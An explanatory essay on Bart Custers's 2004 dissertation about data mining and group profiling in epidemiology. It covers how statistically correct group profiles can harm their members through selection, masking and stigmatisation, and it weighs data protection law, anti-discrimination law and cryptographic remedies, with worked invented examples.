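# Bart Custers's "The Power of Knowledge" (2004) on data mining and group profiling

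## What is the book about, and what is a group profile?

Bart Custers's *The Power of Knowledge* (2004) studies the moral problems that arise when institutions use computers to search medical data for patterns and then treat people according to the results. Custers argues that statistical profiles of groups can harm the people in those groups, and that European data protection law governs personal data and so does not necessarily cover such profiles. Custers considers legal and cryptographic remedies, and argues that ethics, law and technology can supplement one another.

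The book is Custers's doctoral dissertation, dated 22 October 2004. Wolf Legal Publishers published it the same year with the subtitle *Ethical, Legal and Technological Aspects of Data Mining and Group Profiling in Epidemiology*. It covers the three disciplines in 229 pages, a mixture that fits Custers's background in law and physics. Custers is now professor of Law and Data Science at Leiden, and Leiden University's *Bart Custers* page lists a 2001 conference paper called "The Risks of Epidemiological Data Mining". By May 2002 Custers, then at Tilburg Law School, was speaking on "Benefits and Risks of Data Mining in Epidemiology", according to Tilburg University's *Public Health and Ethical Theory Conference* entry. The book also covers the benefits.

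Epidemiology is the study of the distribution of disease and its causes in populations, so it necessarily deals with groups. A pattern in medical data can help an epidemiologist find the cause of a disease, diagnose it, predict its course or choose a treatment. The same pattern can help an insurer decide whom to cover, an employer whom to hire and a bank whom to lend to, and it may stigmatise or upset the people it describes. This double use makes epidemiology a good test case. A critic could propose doing without group profiles in direct marketing, but not sensibly in epidemiology, where the link between smoking and lung cancer is itself a group profile.

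The groups Custers describes include people who share a postcode, people who eat peanut butter, and carriers of particular DNA, so a group need not be a community in any ordinary sense.

### From records to action

In *Data Dilemmas in the Information Society*, the opening chapter of a later book on discrimination and privacy, Custers (2013) defines data mining as the automated analysis of data, using mathematical algorithms, to find new patterns and relations. In ordinary statistics, a researcher usually starts with a hypothesis and checks it against a sample. Data mining software can do that too, but it can also generate many hypotheses and test them against a whole database, so nobody has to know beforehand what to look for.

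Data mining is the third of five steps in knowledge discovery in databases (KDD), a process that runs from collecting data to acting on the patterns found. As an invented example, suppose that a regional health service wants to know more about chronic lung disease among 40,000 adults.

The first step is to collect data, either by asking people for it directly or by drawing on existing databases, some of which were built for other purposes. The health service sends out a questionnaire about smoking and work, and adds diagnoses from family doctors and prescriptions that pharmacies recorded for billing. None of the patients gave their data for the purpose of comparing neighbourhoods.

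The service then prepares the data by turning dates of birth into five-year age bands, shortening full addresses to postcode areas, and grouping asthma, chronic bronchitis and emphysema under "chronic lung disease". These choices determine which patterns anyone can find afterwards. If the service had merged its postcodes into provinces, a difference between two neighbourhoods would have disappeared.

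Custers names three data mining techniques that matter most for group profiling. Clustering forms groups of people with similar properties, classification sorts people into classes fixed beforehand, and regression describes the data with a mathematical function. The health service runs a classification algorithm to see which characteristics separate people with lung disease from those without it. It finds many weak relations and a stronger one, between lung disease and living in the postcode area around the harbour. Of the 1,200 adults there, 144 (12%) have a chronic lung disease, compared with 2,328 (6%) of the other 38,800.

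The fourth step is interpretation, in which someone has to turn the output into a table, a graph or a causal explanation. The harbour air may be bad, the houses may be damp, or the residents may be older or smoke more. The postcode is now also an indicator of health, so an organisation could use a trivial characteristic in place of a sensitive one, which Custers calls masking.

The next step is to act on the results. The health service might measure the air and send a van to offer lung tests. An insurer that obtained the same table might turn down applicants from the harbour without asking them any medical questions, even though 1,056 of the 1,200 residents have no lung disease. Custers adds that steps can be repeated. For example, the service can return to the first step and collect data on housing if the table does not answer its question. The insurer has less reason to do this, because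 the correlation serves its purpose whatever the cause.

### What counts as knowledge

"Knowledge" in the book's title means a pattern that is "interesting and certain enough for a user". Custers defines a pattern as a statement about a set of data that is simpler than a list of all the facts in it. For example, "Harbour residents have lung disease twice as often as other people in the region" is a pattern because it replaces thousands of rows.

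That wording very probably appeared in the 2004 book. *D7.2*, a report on profiling by the European research network FIDIS, quotes it as Custers's definition, and a FIDIS bibliography lists the book. Custers also uses the wording in the 2013 chapter and in a 2018 encyclopedia entry, *Data Mining and Profiling*. But the idea is older than the dissertation. In the 2013 chapter, Custers traces it to computer scientists of the 1990s, including William Frawley, Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro and Christopher Matheus.

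Interest has three parts, each of which depends on something about the user:

- Novelty depends on what the user already knows. That other people know the pattern does not matter. Custers's example of a pattern without novelty is that only people over 18 have car accidents, which surprises nobody in countries where people cannot drive before that age.
- Usefulness depends on the user's goal. A seller of CDs has no use for a pattern about people who buy many books. Custers divides usefulness into efficacy, the extent to which a pattern helps to reach the goal, and efficiency, the speed or ease with which it does so.
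- Non-triviality depends on the user's means. A plain average is too easy to compute to be interesting, while a result that the user lacks the means to interpret hardly deserves the name of knowledge either.

Certainty seems more objective, and for Custers it depends mainly on data integrity, sample size and statistical significance. Integrity means the data are accurate and complete, which they often are not. Custers mentions databases in which suspiciously many people have their birthday on 1 January, because the system required a date and 1-1 is the easiest to type. In the health service's records, such errors would put some patients in the wrong age band.

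Custers's rule of thumb is that a sample needs at least about 300 items for acceptable reliability. The harbour group, with 1,200 members, is well above that, and the usual calculation gives its 12% rate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 14%. Three patients among 25 residents of a single street would also be 12%, but a rate based on so few people would be very unreliable.

Significance is about whether a result could be a coincidence. If someone tosses a coin a hundred times and gets 49 heads and 51 tails, chance explains it. But a fair coin would give a split of 30 and 70, or one more uneven, less than once in 10,000 such series. The harbour had 144 cases, while the regional rate of 6% would lead one to expect 72, and chance would seldom move that number by more than about 16 either way.

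Data mining complicates this test. If the health service checks 1,000 relations at the usual 95% level, about 50 will look significant even if none is real. The harbour result would still be significant after allowing for this, but many weaker patterns would not, and Custers acknowledges that only a very small percentage of what data mining finds may be useful.

Custers calls knowledge a subjective term because he defines it in terms of the user's knowledge, goals and means. A relation between eating vegetables and health may be knowledge to an insurance company but not to an employment agency. The harbour pattern may be knowledge to the health service but already familiar to a doctor who has practised there for twenty years. Certainty also depends partly on the user, who decides whether 95% is enough for the decision or 99% is needed.

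"Subjective" is perhaps too strong, since 144 of the 1,200 people in the records have a lung disease no matter who reads the table. Only the value of that fact depends on the reader. But the definition matters for group profiling because all its criteria are those of the party that uses the pattern, not of the people it describes. An insurer can have knowledge of the harbour residents, in this sense, without understanding why they fall ill and without the residents being aware that anyone has grouped them.

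The user's purpose may influence the process even earlier than the five steps suggest. FIDIS compares them with CRISP-DM, an industry standard for data mining that begins with a phase of "business understanding", before anyone looks at the data. In that model, the user's goals influence which data an organisation gathers, as well as which patterns it keeps.

### Persons, groups and averages

When the knowledge is about people, it takes the form of a profile, which is a property or a collection of properties. A personal profile describes one individual. Custers's invented example is John Doe, who is 44 and married, has two children, earns 25,000 euros a year and was in hospital last year with lung cancer. A group profile describes a group of people. It may contain something already known, such as smokers living on average a few years less than non-smokers, or something new, such as the residents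 of one postcode area having an unusually high chance of asthma. The link it describes does not have to be causal, as in Custers's imagined finding that drivers of red cars get colon cancer more often than drivers of blue ones.

Custers divides group profiles into distributive and non-distributive ones, a distinction he credits to the ethicist Anton Vedder. Vedder (1998), in *Het einde van de individualiteit?* ("The end of individuality?"), compares a group profile to a sentence whose subject picks out the group and whose predicate gives the property. For example, the subject might be the staff of a certain supermarket in Utrecht. "They each received a bonus of 250 guilders last year" is a distributive profile because the property holds for every member as an individual, and one can check it for any of them without looking at the rest. "They run a raised risk of lung disease" is non-distributive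 because it is true of the group, and true of individuals only as members of it.

The difference is often unclear in everyday language. Vedder's example is the statement that the breadwinners of one postcode area earn more than those of another. If it means that every breadwinner in the first area earns more than any breadwinner in the second, it is distributive. If it compares the two totals, we can't tell from it how the money is spread within either area, and some people in the richer one may be poor.

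A useful test of a group property is whether it still applies to someone who leaves the group. In *Why data protection and transparency are not enough when facing social problems*, Vedder (2018) imagines a woman called Mary who owns a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier, and imagines that data mining has shown that owners of both run, on average, a relatively high risk of an incurable disease. If the property is non-distributive, Mary may stop being "at high risk" by selling the car. She may also have been in perfect health all along. Vedder argues that "Mary is at high risk" can be true of her as a member of the group while "Mary has excellent prospects" is true of her as an individual.

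Profiles that state a probability are the difficult case. In his section of the FIDIS report, Vedder compares two groups. In the first, every member has a 30% chance of dying before the age of 30, and he calls that profile distributive. In the second, 30% is the average chance across the members, and the profile is non-distributive. Suppose that each group has 100 members, and that in the second group 20 people have a 90% chance and 80 have a 15% chance. Both groups can expect 30 early deaths, so a life insurer that charged everyone for a 30% risk would do equally well from either. But in the second group that price is wrong for every member, since 20 people pay far too little and 80 pay double what their risk warrants.

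The contrast is clear, but it is hard to reconcile with Vedder's earlier text. In 1998 Vedder treated a profile as distributive only if it contained no chances, averages or comparisons of relative frequency, directly or indirectly. By that rule, a 30% chance would make a profile non-distributive even if every member had that chance. The later version is better because it depends on whether the property holds for each person, not on how the profile is worded, but it is also harder to apply. For example, each child of a parent with Huntington's disease, a hereditary brain disorder, has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, so every member of the group seems to have the same chance. After a genetic test, each child is known either to carry the gene or not, and the 50% becomes an average. Whether a risk is distributive can therefore depend on how much is known about the individuals.

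Most of the profiles that concern Custers are easy to classify. The harbour's 12% is the rate of lung disease among its residents, and no individual resident, sick or healthy, has that rate as a property. This is also why it fits poorly into a law about personal data. If someone knows that all the supermarket's employees received a bonus and that a certain woman works there, they know that she received one. Knowing that she lives by the harbour tells them much less about her lungs, though an insurer may treat her as if the figure described her personally.

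## How can a profile of a group harm the people in it?

In 1999 Vedder gave the name de-individualisation to the tendency to judge and treat people by their group's characteristics instead of their own characteristics and merits. He expected computerised group profiling to strengthen it. He had written a year earlier that insurers would refuse perfectly healthy people because their group had a poor health profile, and that lenders would refuse people who always paid on time because their group had a reputation for paying late. He called this brute bad luck. Other people would have the dumb luck of belonging to a group with a good profile, but Vedder feared that there would be far fewer of them. An organisation that selects by group often examines the remaining candidates individually, so it can still turn away a sick person from a healthy neighbourhood. By then it has already rejected healthy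 people from unhealthy neighbourhoods.

In 2003, a year before the dissertation, Custers argued that more accurate profiles would solve only part of the problem. People can suffer when others judge them by characteristics they do not have, and a more accurate profile leads to fewer such mistakes. But he argued that even a perfectly reliable profile can lead to unjustifiable treatment.

### Correct statistics and misjudged people

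In the 2013 chapter, Custers separates the reliability of a profile from the reliability of its use. A profile stating that 80% of motels are next to highways is certain if someone has counted every motel. It is less certain if it comes from a sample of 300, and it becomes less reliable whenever a motel opens or closes. To illustrate the reliability of use, Custers imagines a neighbourhood with 80% unemployment, where the local government sends everyone a letter about unemployment benefits. Even if the figure is exact, some of the letters go to people who have jobs.

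The gap can be much larger. In a second invented postcode area, 12% of the 1,000 residents have a certain disease, compared with 6% of people nationally. The figure comes from a full count, so it has no sampling error. An insurer that refuses all the residents refuses 120 people who have the disease and 880 who do not. The profile is correct, but only about one in eight of the people refused is ill with the disease. The insurer doesn't gain much either. It would expect 60 cases among 1,000 average applicants, so it avoids 60 extra cases by refusing 880 people who do not have the disease.

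Suppose the insurer then learns that 200 residents of the same area are over sixty and used to work in one factory, and that 80 of them have the disease. If it refuses only these 200 people, it turns away 120 healthy people instead of 880, and accepts 40 who are ill. Now suppose it finds a profile that fits the 120 ill residents and nobody else. It no longer misjudges anyone, but 120 people cannot get insurance because they are ill. Whether that is fair depends on what insurance is for, not on how accurate the profile is.

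The healthy residents can complain that the insurer treats them as if they were ill, while the ill residents can complain that it excludes them for something they did not choose. Vedder (1997), in *Privatization, Information Technology and Privacy*, notes that people mostly appeal to equality of opportunity when selection depends on an involuntary trait, such as sex or, usually, state of health. Someone an insurer refuses because of a group profile did not choose the trait either, and may not even have it.

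Unreliable use of a profile is not always harmful. An employed person who receives a letter about unemployment benefits can throw it away, but a healthy person whom an insurer refuses may have no other way to cover a serious risk. The reliability of use measures how often a decision fits the person, not how much harm it does when it doesn't fit.

### Selection and masking

In *Data Mining and Profiling*, Custers warns that selection can become unjustified discrimination when the profile contains a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity or gender, and someone bases a decision on it. This discrimination can be unintentional. In an example from the 2013 chapter, the police watch only minority neighbourhoods, so their database fills up with people from minorities. When they later search it for criminals, they find only criminals from minorities.

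Masking makes discrimination harder to notice. Custers uses an invented link between red cars and colon cancer, which would make the colour of a car information about health. Most people would give that colour on a form without hesitation. Vedder had already imagined a life insurer that compares health data with car ownership data, then asks applicants only what type of car they have.

Postcodes work in the same way. Redlining originally meant denying products and services in neighbourhoods that companies had marked with a red line on a map. It discriminated against black residents of American inner cities. Custers extends the term to databases, where characteristics other than neighbourhood can be the basis for exclusion.

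The law may treat the open and the masked version differently. Custers suggests that an insurer may be free to refuse everyone in a postcode, since companies can choose where they operate, while anti-discrimination law may forbid it to refuse people on the basis of sensitive data. Yet in the invented area the postcode is by far the cruder criterion, because it excludes 880 healthy people whom a question about their health would not exclude.

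Applicants would also have trouble finding out that a profile had been used against them. Vedder's 1997 example is the organisations that ran Dutch social health insurance for about 60% of the population. They held detailed records of the care people had received, and the government had begun to let them compete and to ally with private insurers. A private insurer could refuse someone supplementary health cover or life insurance without giving a reason, so a refusal based on a postcode profile would look like any other. Vedder was warning about what could happen, and wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet sold the profiles or used them to refuse applicants.

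### Harms that need no refusal

The 2013 chapter also lists stigmatisation, confrontation with unwanted information, possible loss of autonomy and one-sided supply of information, citing page 77 of *The Power of Knowledge*. These can harm people even if no insurer or employer has ever turned them down. The explanations of how they arise come mostly from other texts.

Stigmatisation starts when a profile becomes public. Schermer (2013), in *Risks of Profiling and the Limits of Data Protection Law*, gives the example of a neighbourhood whose residents have a 20% higher chance than average of defaulting on a loan. People who believe this may decide the neighbourhood is "bad" and treat its residents accordingly, whether or not the figure is correct. The actual difference can be small. If 5 in 100 borrowers default on average, a 20% higher chance means 6 in 100, and the other 94 still repay. A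 profile that links a group to a relatively high chance of HIV infection, one of Vedder's examples of a group property, could do far more damage to a person's standing.

Custers points out that most countries have laws on equal treatment and on privacy, but knows of none against stigmatisation or de-individualisation. A likely reason is that discrimination usually involves a decision, by an employer or insurer for example, that leaves a particular person worse off, and a court can compare that person with someone else. Stigmatisation consists of changes in the opinions of many people, so there is often no decision for a court to annul. Defamation law mainly protects identifiable people against false statements, whereas a profile may be true and name no one. Some countries punish insults to ethnic or religious groups, but such laws are of little use to people who share only a postcode. The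 group is also badly placed to act for itself because, as Vedder observes, its members mostly don't know that they belong to it, and they have no organisation or special loyalty to one another.

A more private harm is learning something you did not want to know. *Data Mining and Profiling* gives the example of life expectancy, where a person who never asked may learn that people like them tend to die early. Some lawyers and ethicists claim a right not to know such things, and the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine requires respect for a person's wish not to be informed about their own health. A doctor with a test result can respect that wish by asking the patient first. This is much harder with a group profile, which may reach people through a newspaper. Even asking residents whether they want to know about a risk in their postcode area reveals that there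 probably is one. In the invented area, most of the people frightened by the news would be healthy. But some of the 120 ill residents might see a doctor in time because of the news, so secrecy could also do harm.

Profiling can reduce people's autonomy in several ways. Custers (2012), in *Predicting Data that People Refuse to Disclose*, notes that data are sometimes missing because people did not want to give them. Data mining is good at predicting missing data, so an organisation can predict what a person withheld, and the refusal achieves very little. Vedder worried that an abstraction of the group would increasingly represent people in their dealings with others, and that people would have only a limited say in how it represented them. Schermer adds that fear of government data mining may discourage people from political activity, even if the profiling doesn't work.

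One-sided supply of information occurs when a profile determines who hears about something. In Vedder's example, an insurer looks for streets where people have good health prospects and sends an attractive offer to "the residents of this street". People two streets away never learn that the offer exists, so they are even less likely to complain than rejected applicants, who at least know that they applied.

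### What data mining changed

People drew conclusions about groups long before computers, and insurers did it professionally. Custers gives four reasons why profiling by data mining may still differ from older statistical methods.

Data mining differs from traditional research partly in scale. Testing twice as many hypotheses in the traditional way requires about twice as many researchers, while software can test hundreds or thousands without extra staff. Custers acknowledges that this makes known problems more severe but does not necessarily create new ones.

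Data mining also finds relations that are not causal. Traditional research usually looks for causes, but data mining can investigate every relation in a database, and few of those are directly causal. Users may not mind, since they are often interested only in what a correlation predicts, according to FIDIS's *Descriptive analysis and inventory of profiling practices*. Profiles built on non-causal relations are hard to anticipate. A smoker can guess that an insurer will ask about smoking, but a driver has no reason to think that the colour of a car matters.

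Custers's next reason is that trivial facts can be linked to sensitive ones, which is also what makes masking possible. People who supply only trivial information may reveal something sensitive without knowing it, because they do not know which groups they belong to or what others have found out about those groups.

Lastly, profiles go out of date, but old ones can stay in circulation. Once information has spread through copies, it is practically impossible to withdraw, and even deleted data can often be recovered. If the rate of disease in the invented area fell from 12% to 6%, an insurer could still be using the old table years later.

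These reasons are not equally strong. Digital records in general persist, and the results of an ordinary survey can be copied just as easily. The link between trivial and sensitive facts largely follows from the search for non-causal relations, since hardly anyone would otherwise think of comparing car colours with cancer. The real change is that data mining makes it easy to search automatically through relations that nobody had a reason to suspect.

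Vedder had made a similar comparison in 1998. Dutch insurers had long based some premiums on burglary and theft in regions of three or four provinces, and nobody had objected. New technology let them focus on a single postcode area, use more kinds of data and hide a significant profile behind a trivial characteristic. Vedder concluded that the problems were growing and taking a somewhat different form, but were not entirely new.

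### The benefits, and Schauer's objection

Custers is not against profiling, and the 2013 chapter gives examples of its benefits. If baby food turns out to contain poison, tracing every buyer may take too long, but a news item and advertisements in parents' magazines can reach most of them quickly. A group profile can also find people whom a personal profile would miss, such as a woman who never travels but would like a travel guide so she can join in her neighbours' conversations. Profiles can help doctors identify and treat people at high risk of lung cancer earlier. Where a database contains many examples, its patterns may also help avoid human prejudice.

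The same profile can help or harm people, depending on who uses it. In the invented area, a health service that tested all 1,000 residents would find 120 cases, while elsewhere it would need about 2,000 tests to find as many. It would treat the same 880 healthy people as possible patients, but they would spend about an hour on a test and keep their insurance. So applying a group's figure to a person it doesn't fit is not wrong in itself.

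The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer went further in defending generalisation in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). According to Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), his model is the actuary. When Schauer buys a sports car, his insurer charges him for the risky driving of sports-car owners in general, even though he could prove that he doesn't drive that way. This is de-individualisation by Vedder's definition, and most people accept it as unavoidable.

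Schauer also doubts that there is a real alternative. In *Profiling and Particularity*, a lecture that discusses both Schauer and Vedder, Barocas (2019) quotes Schauer's view that "all evidence is in the final analysis probabilistic". Suppose that the insurer ignores postcodes and gives every applicant a medical test. A bad result counts against an applicant only because people with such results have often become ill in the past. The insurer is still judging applicants by a group, but the group is now people with the same test result instead of people from the same area. Liu and Liang (2020) make the same point about someone who calls another person "sweetie". The word suggests that the two are a couple only because, usually, only couples talk like that, even though it looks like evidence about those two people in particular. Schauer adds that individual assessments leave room for idiosyncratic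 judgement, and so are often less accurate than a formula.

I find no good reply to this on behalf of the strong view that judging people by their group is always wrong.

 

The strong view also implies that some harmless behaviour is wrong. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) describes a lost child in a grocery store who looks for someone in a uniform and expects help. The child treats that person as a generic employee but does nothing wrong. Beeghly keeps the complaint "you haven't treated me as an individual" but gives it a smaller role in explaining when stereotyping is wrong.

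The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Barocas quotes, offers a weaker standard. Treating someone as an individual means considering all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. Because information costs money, generalising is sometimes justified even though it treats some people in ways they do not deserve. The letter about unemployment benefits meets this standard, since checking everyone's employment would probably cost more than the wasted postage. The insurer fails to meet it if a short medical questionnaire would have separated most of the healthy residents from the ill.

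Awkwardly, this standard requires the insurer to collect more personal data to be fair to the healthy residents. It also doesn't help the 120 residents who are ill, because the more the insurer knows about them, the more certain it is to refuse them. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, instead bases the requirement on respect for autonomy, which is also compatible with generalising. Beeghly argues that neither account yields a successful theory of wrongful stereotyping.

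The case for the ill residents must rest on justice, and Schauer's position allows for such an argument. He holds that some generalisations about women are wrong even when they are statistically rational. He also opposes ethnic profiling at airports, partly because people tend to overuse traits that are easy to see, and partly because avoiding it may only require passengers to arrive half an hour earlier. In *Differences That Make a Difference*, Hinsch (2022) also accepts that profiling is a universal feature of human thinking and not wrong in itself, but argues that statistically sound profiles can still be objectionable on grounds of fairness and justice. Schauer's objection therefore does not defeat Custers's 2003 claim that perfect reliability does not guarantee justifiable treatment, although de-individualisation alone cannot support that claim.

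Schauer's defence is least convincing for stigmatisation. He thinks it is normal to choose the second subway car when the first is full of young men with tattoos and shaved heads, and avoiding a "bad" neighbourhood may be just as reasonable. But the residents live with the combined effect of many such choices, and no one making them has any reason to consider that effect.

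## Which remedies does the book weigh, and how well do they work?

Custers looked for remedies in data protection, public health and anti-discrimination law, and in cryptography. In 2004, each body of law covered some of the harms of group profiling, but an insurer that selected applicants by postcode could largely avoid all three.

### Three bodies of law

European data protection law then rested on the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which every member state had to write into national law. The directive covered information about identified or identifiable people, with tighter limits on data about health, ethnic origin and a few other sensitive subjects. A health service needed a legal ground to collect diagnoses, and patients could ask what it held about them. But the directive did not cover the finding that 12% of harbour residents have lung disease, because that finding is not about any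 identifiable person.

The directive also required organisations to specify beforehand what they would use personal data for. In *Ethical issues in web data mining*, van Wel and Royakkers (2004) point out that data miners can hardly do this, because they don't know which patterns they will find and often work with old data. The rule was less of an obstacle in practice, since the directive let organisations reuse data for statistics if there were suitable safeguards. Under its preamble, those safeguards had to rule out using the data to support decisions about particular individuals. A strict reader could take this as a ban on selecting applicants by a profile, but an insurer could reply that it uses only a percentage calculated from the data.

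Public health law can control the medical data used to build a profile. Doctors must keep patients' records confidential, so an insurer can't simply ask for them. In the Netherlands, the Medical Examinations Act, in force since 1998, also limits the medical questions and tests that insurers and employers may use. Neither rule helps the harbour residents much, because confidentiality doesn't stop doctors from supplying anonymous data for research, and an insurer can use postcodes without asking any medical questions. Patient law in many countries also grants a right not to know incidental results of tests and screening. Vedder asks whether this right should cover the findings of data mining too.

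Anti-discrimination law comes closest to dealing with masking, because it prohibits some uses of apparently neutral criteria. A European directive of 2000 treats such a criterion as indirect discrimination if it puts people of a certain racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. If most harbour residents belonged to one ethnic minority, refusing the whole postcode could be illegal even if the insurer had never recorded anyone's ethnicity. The insurer would have to show that it needed the postcode, which would be difficult if a short medical questionnaire worked better.

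However, the law protects only the characteristics it lists. If the harbour is ethnically mixed, its residents have no such claim, and neither do people who eat peanut butter. Even people in ill health were only partly protected. Another directive of 2000 banned disability discrimination at work but not in insurance, and in 2006 the European Court of Justice ruled that the directive did not cover dismissal for sickness alone. Vedder adds that data mining can produce many new grounds for treating people differently, and that it is hard to explain why these are unfair when they don't match the traditional ones. In 2013 Custers expected groups defined by such grounds to lack the political power to defend their interests, because their members are scattered through society and share only a few attributes.

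### When the data are anonymous

The main gap in the 1995 directive arose when an organisation anonymised its data before looking for patterns. FIDIS compares this with data that stayed linked to identifiable people. Those people could ask which categories of data the organisation was processing, who received them and, at least for certain automated decisions, what logic the computer followed. They could also object to their data being used for direct marketing. FIDIS considered even these rights hard to use, because people had control mainly when their data were collected.

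Once the data were anonymous, the directive might not apply to making the profile. In that case, nobody could demand to see the profile or object to it, because legally it was not about any particular person. Anonymising data normally protects people, but here it could also remove their say over a profile that others might later apply to them.

The gap was narrower when a profile was used. Vedder argues that even a non-distributive profile can become personal data once someone applies it to a particular person. An insurer that writes "high risk" in an applicant's file holds information about that applicant, who can ask to see it. But the applicant must first suspect that the entry exists, and can hardly have it corrected if it only records that people in that postcode have a raised risk. The directive also gave people some protection against important decisions made entirely by computer.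 Vedder notes that applying a profile is often a separate step in which a human interprets the output and decides, so this protection would often not have applied.

### What cryptography can hide

One of the two technical remedies is to restrict data coupling, the joining of records about the same person from different databases. FIDIS explains that profiling depends on linking data to the same person, even if nobody knows who that person is. Suppose a hospital and a car registry each replace citizen numbers with codes calculated using their own secret key. The same woman is 7F31 in one database and C092 in the other, and nobody without the keys can match the two. The hospital can still follow her health from year to year, but nobody can combine the databases to find out whether drivers of red cars get colon cancer more often.

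This also obstructs useful research, since an epidemiologist may need to couple a survey about smoking with a register of cancer cases. A trusted organisation could hold the keys and couple data for approved studies, but the protection would then depend on which studies it approved. The remedy also doesn't prevent anyone from finding patterns within a single database. The health service's table already contains both postcodes and diagnoses, so an insurer that obtains it can compare it with the postcode on an application form without a key.

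The other remedy is to make it harder to identify people from data, for example by encrypting names and other identifying details. In the 2013 chapter, Custers describes a survey by the computer scientist Stan Matwin of later techniques that go further, letting several organisations analyse their combined data in encrypted form while protecting the people who supplied it. Even when these techniques work perfectly, they can still produce a group profile, because that is the kind of result the organisations want.

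In an invented example, a hospital releases 200 records without names. Each contains only an area of the city, whether the patient is over sixty, and whether the patient has diabetes.

| Patients | Records | With diabetes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over sixty, from the old town | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All others | 150 | 15 | 10% |

Mrs Jansen is 67, lives in the old town and has never been to this hospital. When she applies for life insurance, she gives her name, date of birth and address. The insurer uses the table to treat her as having a 30% chance of diabetes. None of the 200 records is about her, and better encryption of the patients' names would not have changed the figure. Mühlhoff (2022) describes the same mechanism on a larger scale, where a system matches one person's browsing history or location data against data from many thousands of others. The mechanism works wherever enough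 people disclose sensitive attributes along with ordinary behaviour, so Mrs Jansen cannot prevent it by keeping her own health information private.

### Categorical privacy

In 1998, Vedder proposed widening the concept of privacy to cover cases like this. Categorical privacy, as he called it, is at stake when someone produces or uses information about a fairly easily identifiable group, and this has the same drawbacks for the group's members as a breach of privacy has for an individual. He cared less about the term than about extending privacy to information that is derived from personal data and then applied to individuals as if it were still personal data.

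Lita van Wel and Lambèr Royakkers report the philosopher Herman Tavani's objection that every new technology might then require a new category of privacy. This objection is not very convincing, because Vedder's description refers to what people do with information and would also fit a profile made by hand. The condition that the group be easy to identify is a more serious problem. The residents of a postcode area meet it, but people who own both a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier probably do not. Vedder himself wrote in 2018 that often only those who define such groups, or receive the results directly, can identify them.

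Vedder also saw that the usual privacy protections, which give each person the right to inspect data, correct them or opt out, would not work for groups. One person's refusal does not prevent a group profile, and others may still judge that person by it. If one of the old-town patients with diabetes had withdrawn her record, the diabetes rate would have fallen from 30% to 28.6%, and if a patient without diabetes had withdrawn instead, it would have risen to 30.6%. Vedder concluded that an individual is fairly powerless unless a majority of the group objects.

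Giving the group control instead would hardly work while its members are unorganised and mostly unaware that they belong to it. Even a group that could vote might decide badly, since the healthy majority in the harbour area, for example, could block a profile that would help the ill minority get treatment. *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data* (Helm, 2016) discusses Alessandro Mantelero's proposal to let authorised third parties represent people's common interests, much as consumer law protects people who have no relationship with one another.

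Vedder preferred to regulate how profiles are used. Society could allow risk profiles for epidemiology and ban them for commercial purposes, with technical barriers to keep insurers away from the epidemiologists' results. It could also reconsider the selection itself, for example by barring insurers from selecting on health at all. As a last resort, it could ban the production of certain profiles, which he compared to banning the manufacture of axes instead of only banning attacks with them. He doubted that anyone could stop group profiling in general, and accepted that regulating uses would leave much of the stigmatisation in place.

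Banning particular uses is the most promising of the legal proposals, because a ban applies whether or not the data were anonymous and whether or not applicants know their group. The Netherlands took a similar approach to basic health insurance in 2006, when a new law required insurers to accept every applicant and barred them from varying the premium by health. Insurers could then no longer use a profile of the harbour to refuse anyone basic cover. They could still select applicants for supplementary cover, so the law solved the problem only where legislators were willing to end selection.

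### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

In October 2009 Custers and Schermer began a project with the computer scientist Toon Calders and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky on building legal and ethical rules into data mining algorithms. They tested their ideas on data from Dutch police and justice departments. The project was supposed to last a year, but they continued after finding that discriminatory patterns could remain even after they deleted gender, ethnic background and nationality from the data. Custers, Calders and colleagues published the results in *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society* (2013).

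The reason is that other attributes contain some of the same information. Suppose a bank has decided on 1,000 loan applications, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. Of group A, 80% live in the east of the city, compared with 20% of group B, and everyone else lives in the west. The two groups repay equally well, but prejudiced loan officers approved 40% of group A and 70% of group B in both parts of the city.

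| Postcode | Group A approved | Group B approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 160 of 400 | 70 of 100 | 230 of 500 (46%) |
| West | 40 of 100 | 280 of 400 | 320 of 500 (64%) |

The bank deletes the column that shows the group and trains an algorithm to predict the officers' decisions from the postcode. The most accurate rule is to refuse everyone in the east, where the officers refused most applicants, and approve everyone in the west. This rule approves 100 people from group A (20% of the group) and 400 from group B (80%). The gap between the groups' approval rates was 30 percentage points under the officers and is 60 under the algorithm, even without the group column. It grew because the algorithm turned a moderate difference between the postcodes into an absolute rule. The algorithm also refuses the 100 members of group B who live in the east.

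Calders and Žliobaitė (2013) point out in *Why Unbiased Computational Processes Can Lead to Discriminative Decision Procedures* that if the bank deleted the postcode too, it could also lose legitimate information, such as local property prices. Training a separate model for each group doesn't work either. In their invented example, a university has admitted men with lower test scores than women, and each model learns the old admission standard for its own group.

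Deletion also prevents the bank from measuring the gap. The title of an article by Žliobaitė and Custers (2016) states that models may need sensitive personal data to avoid discriminating. In the University of Helsinki's *Algorithms can be biased if trained on biased data*, Žliobaitė still recommends that the finished algorithm should not use sensitive characteristics, such as ethnicity, as inputs. Data protection here conflicts with anti-discrimination, because the 1995 directive restricted the data a bank would need to check its algorithm. Deletion has nevertheless remained popular, and Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, calls "fairness through unawareness" the still dominant paradigm.

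### Correcting the algorithm

The 2013 volume describes three points at which the bank can make corrections. It can correct the data before training, for example by changing some of the officers' old decisions until both groups have an approval rate of 55% in each postcode, so that the postcode no longer predicts approval. It can also constrain the learning, for example by making the algorithm reject any rule under which the groups' approval rates differ by more than 10 percentage points. Or it can adjust the finished model. Sicco Verwer and Calders give the example of a model that labels men as high-income above $90,000 and women above $75,000. This immediately reduces the difference between the groups, but the label for someone who earns $80,000 now depends on gender, which is itself a way of judging people by their group.

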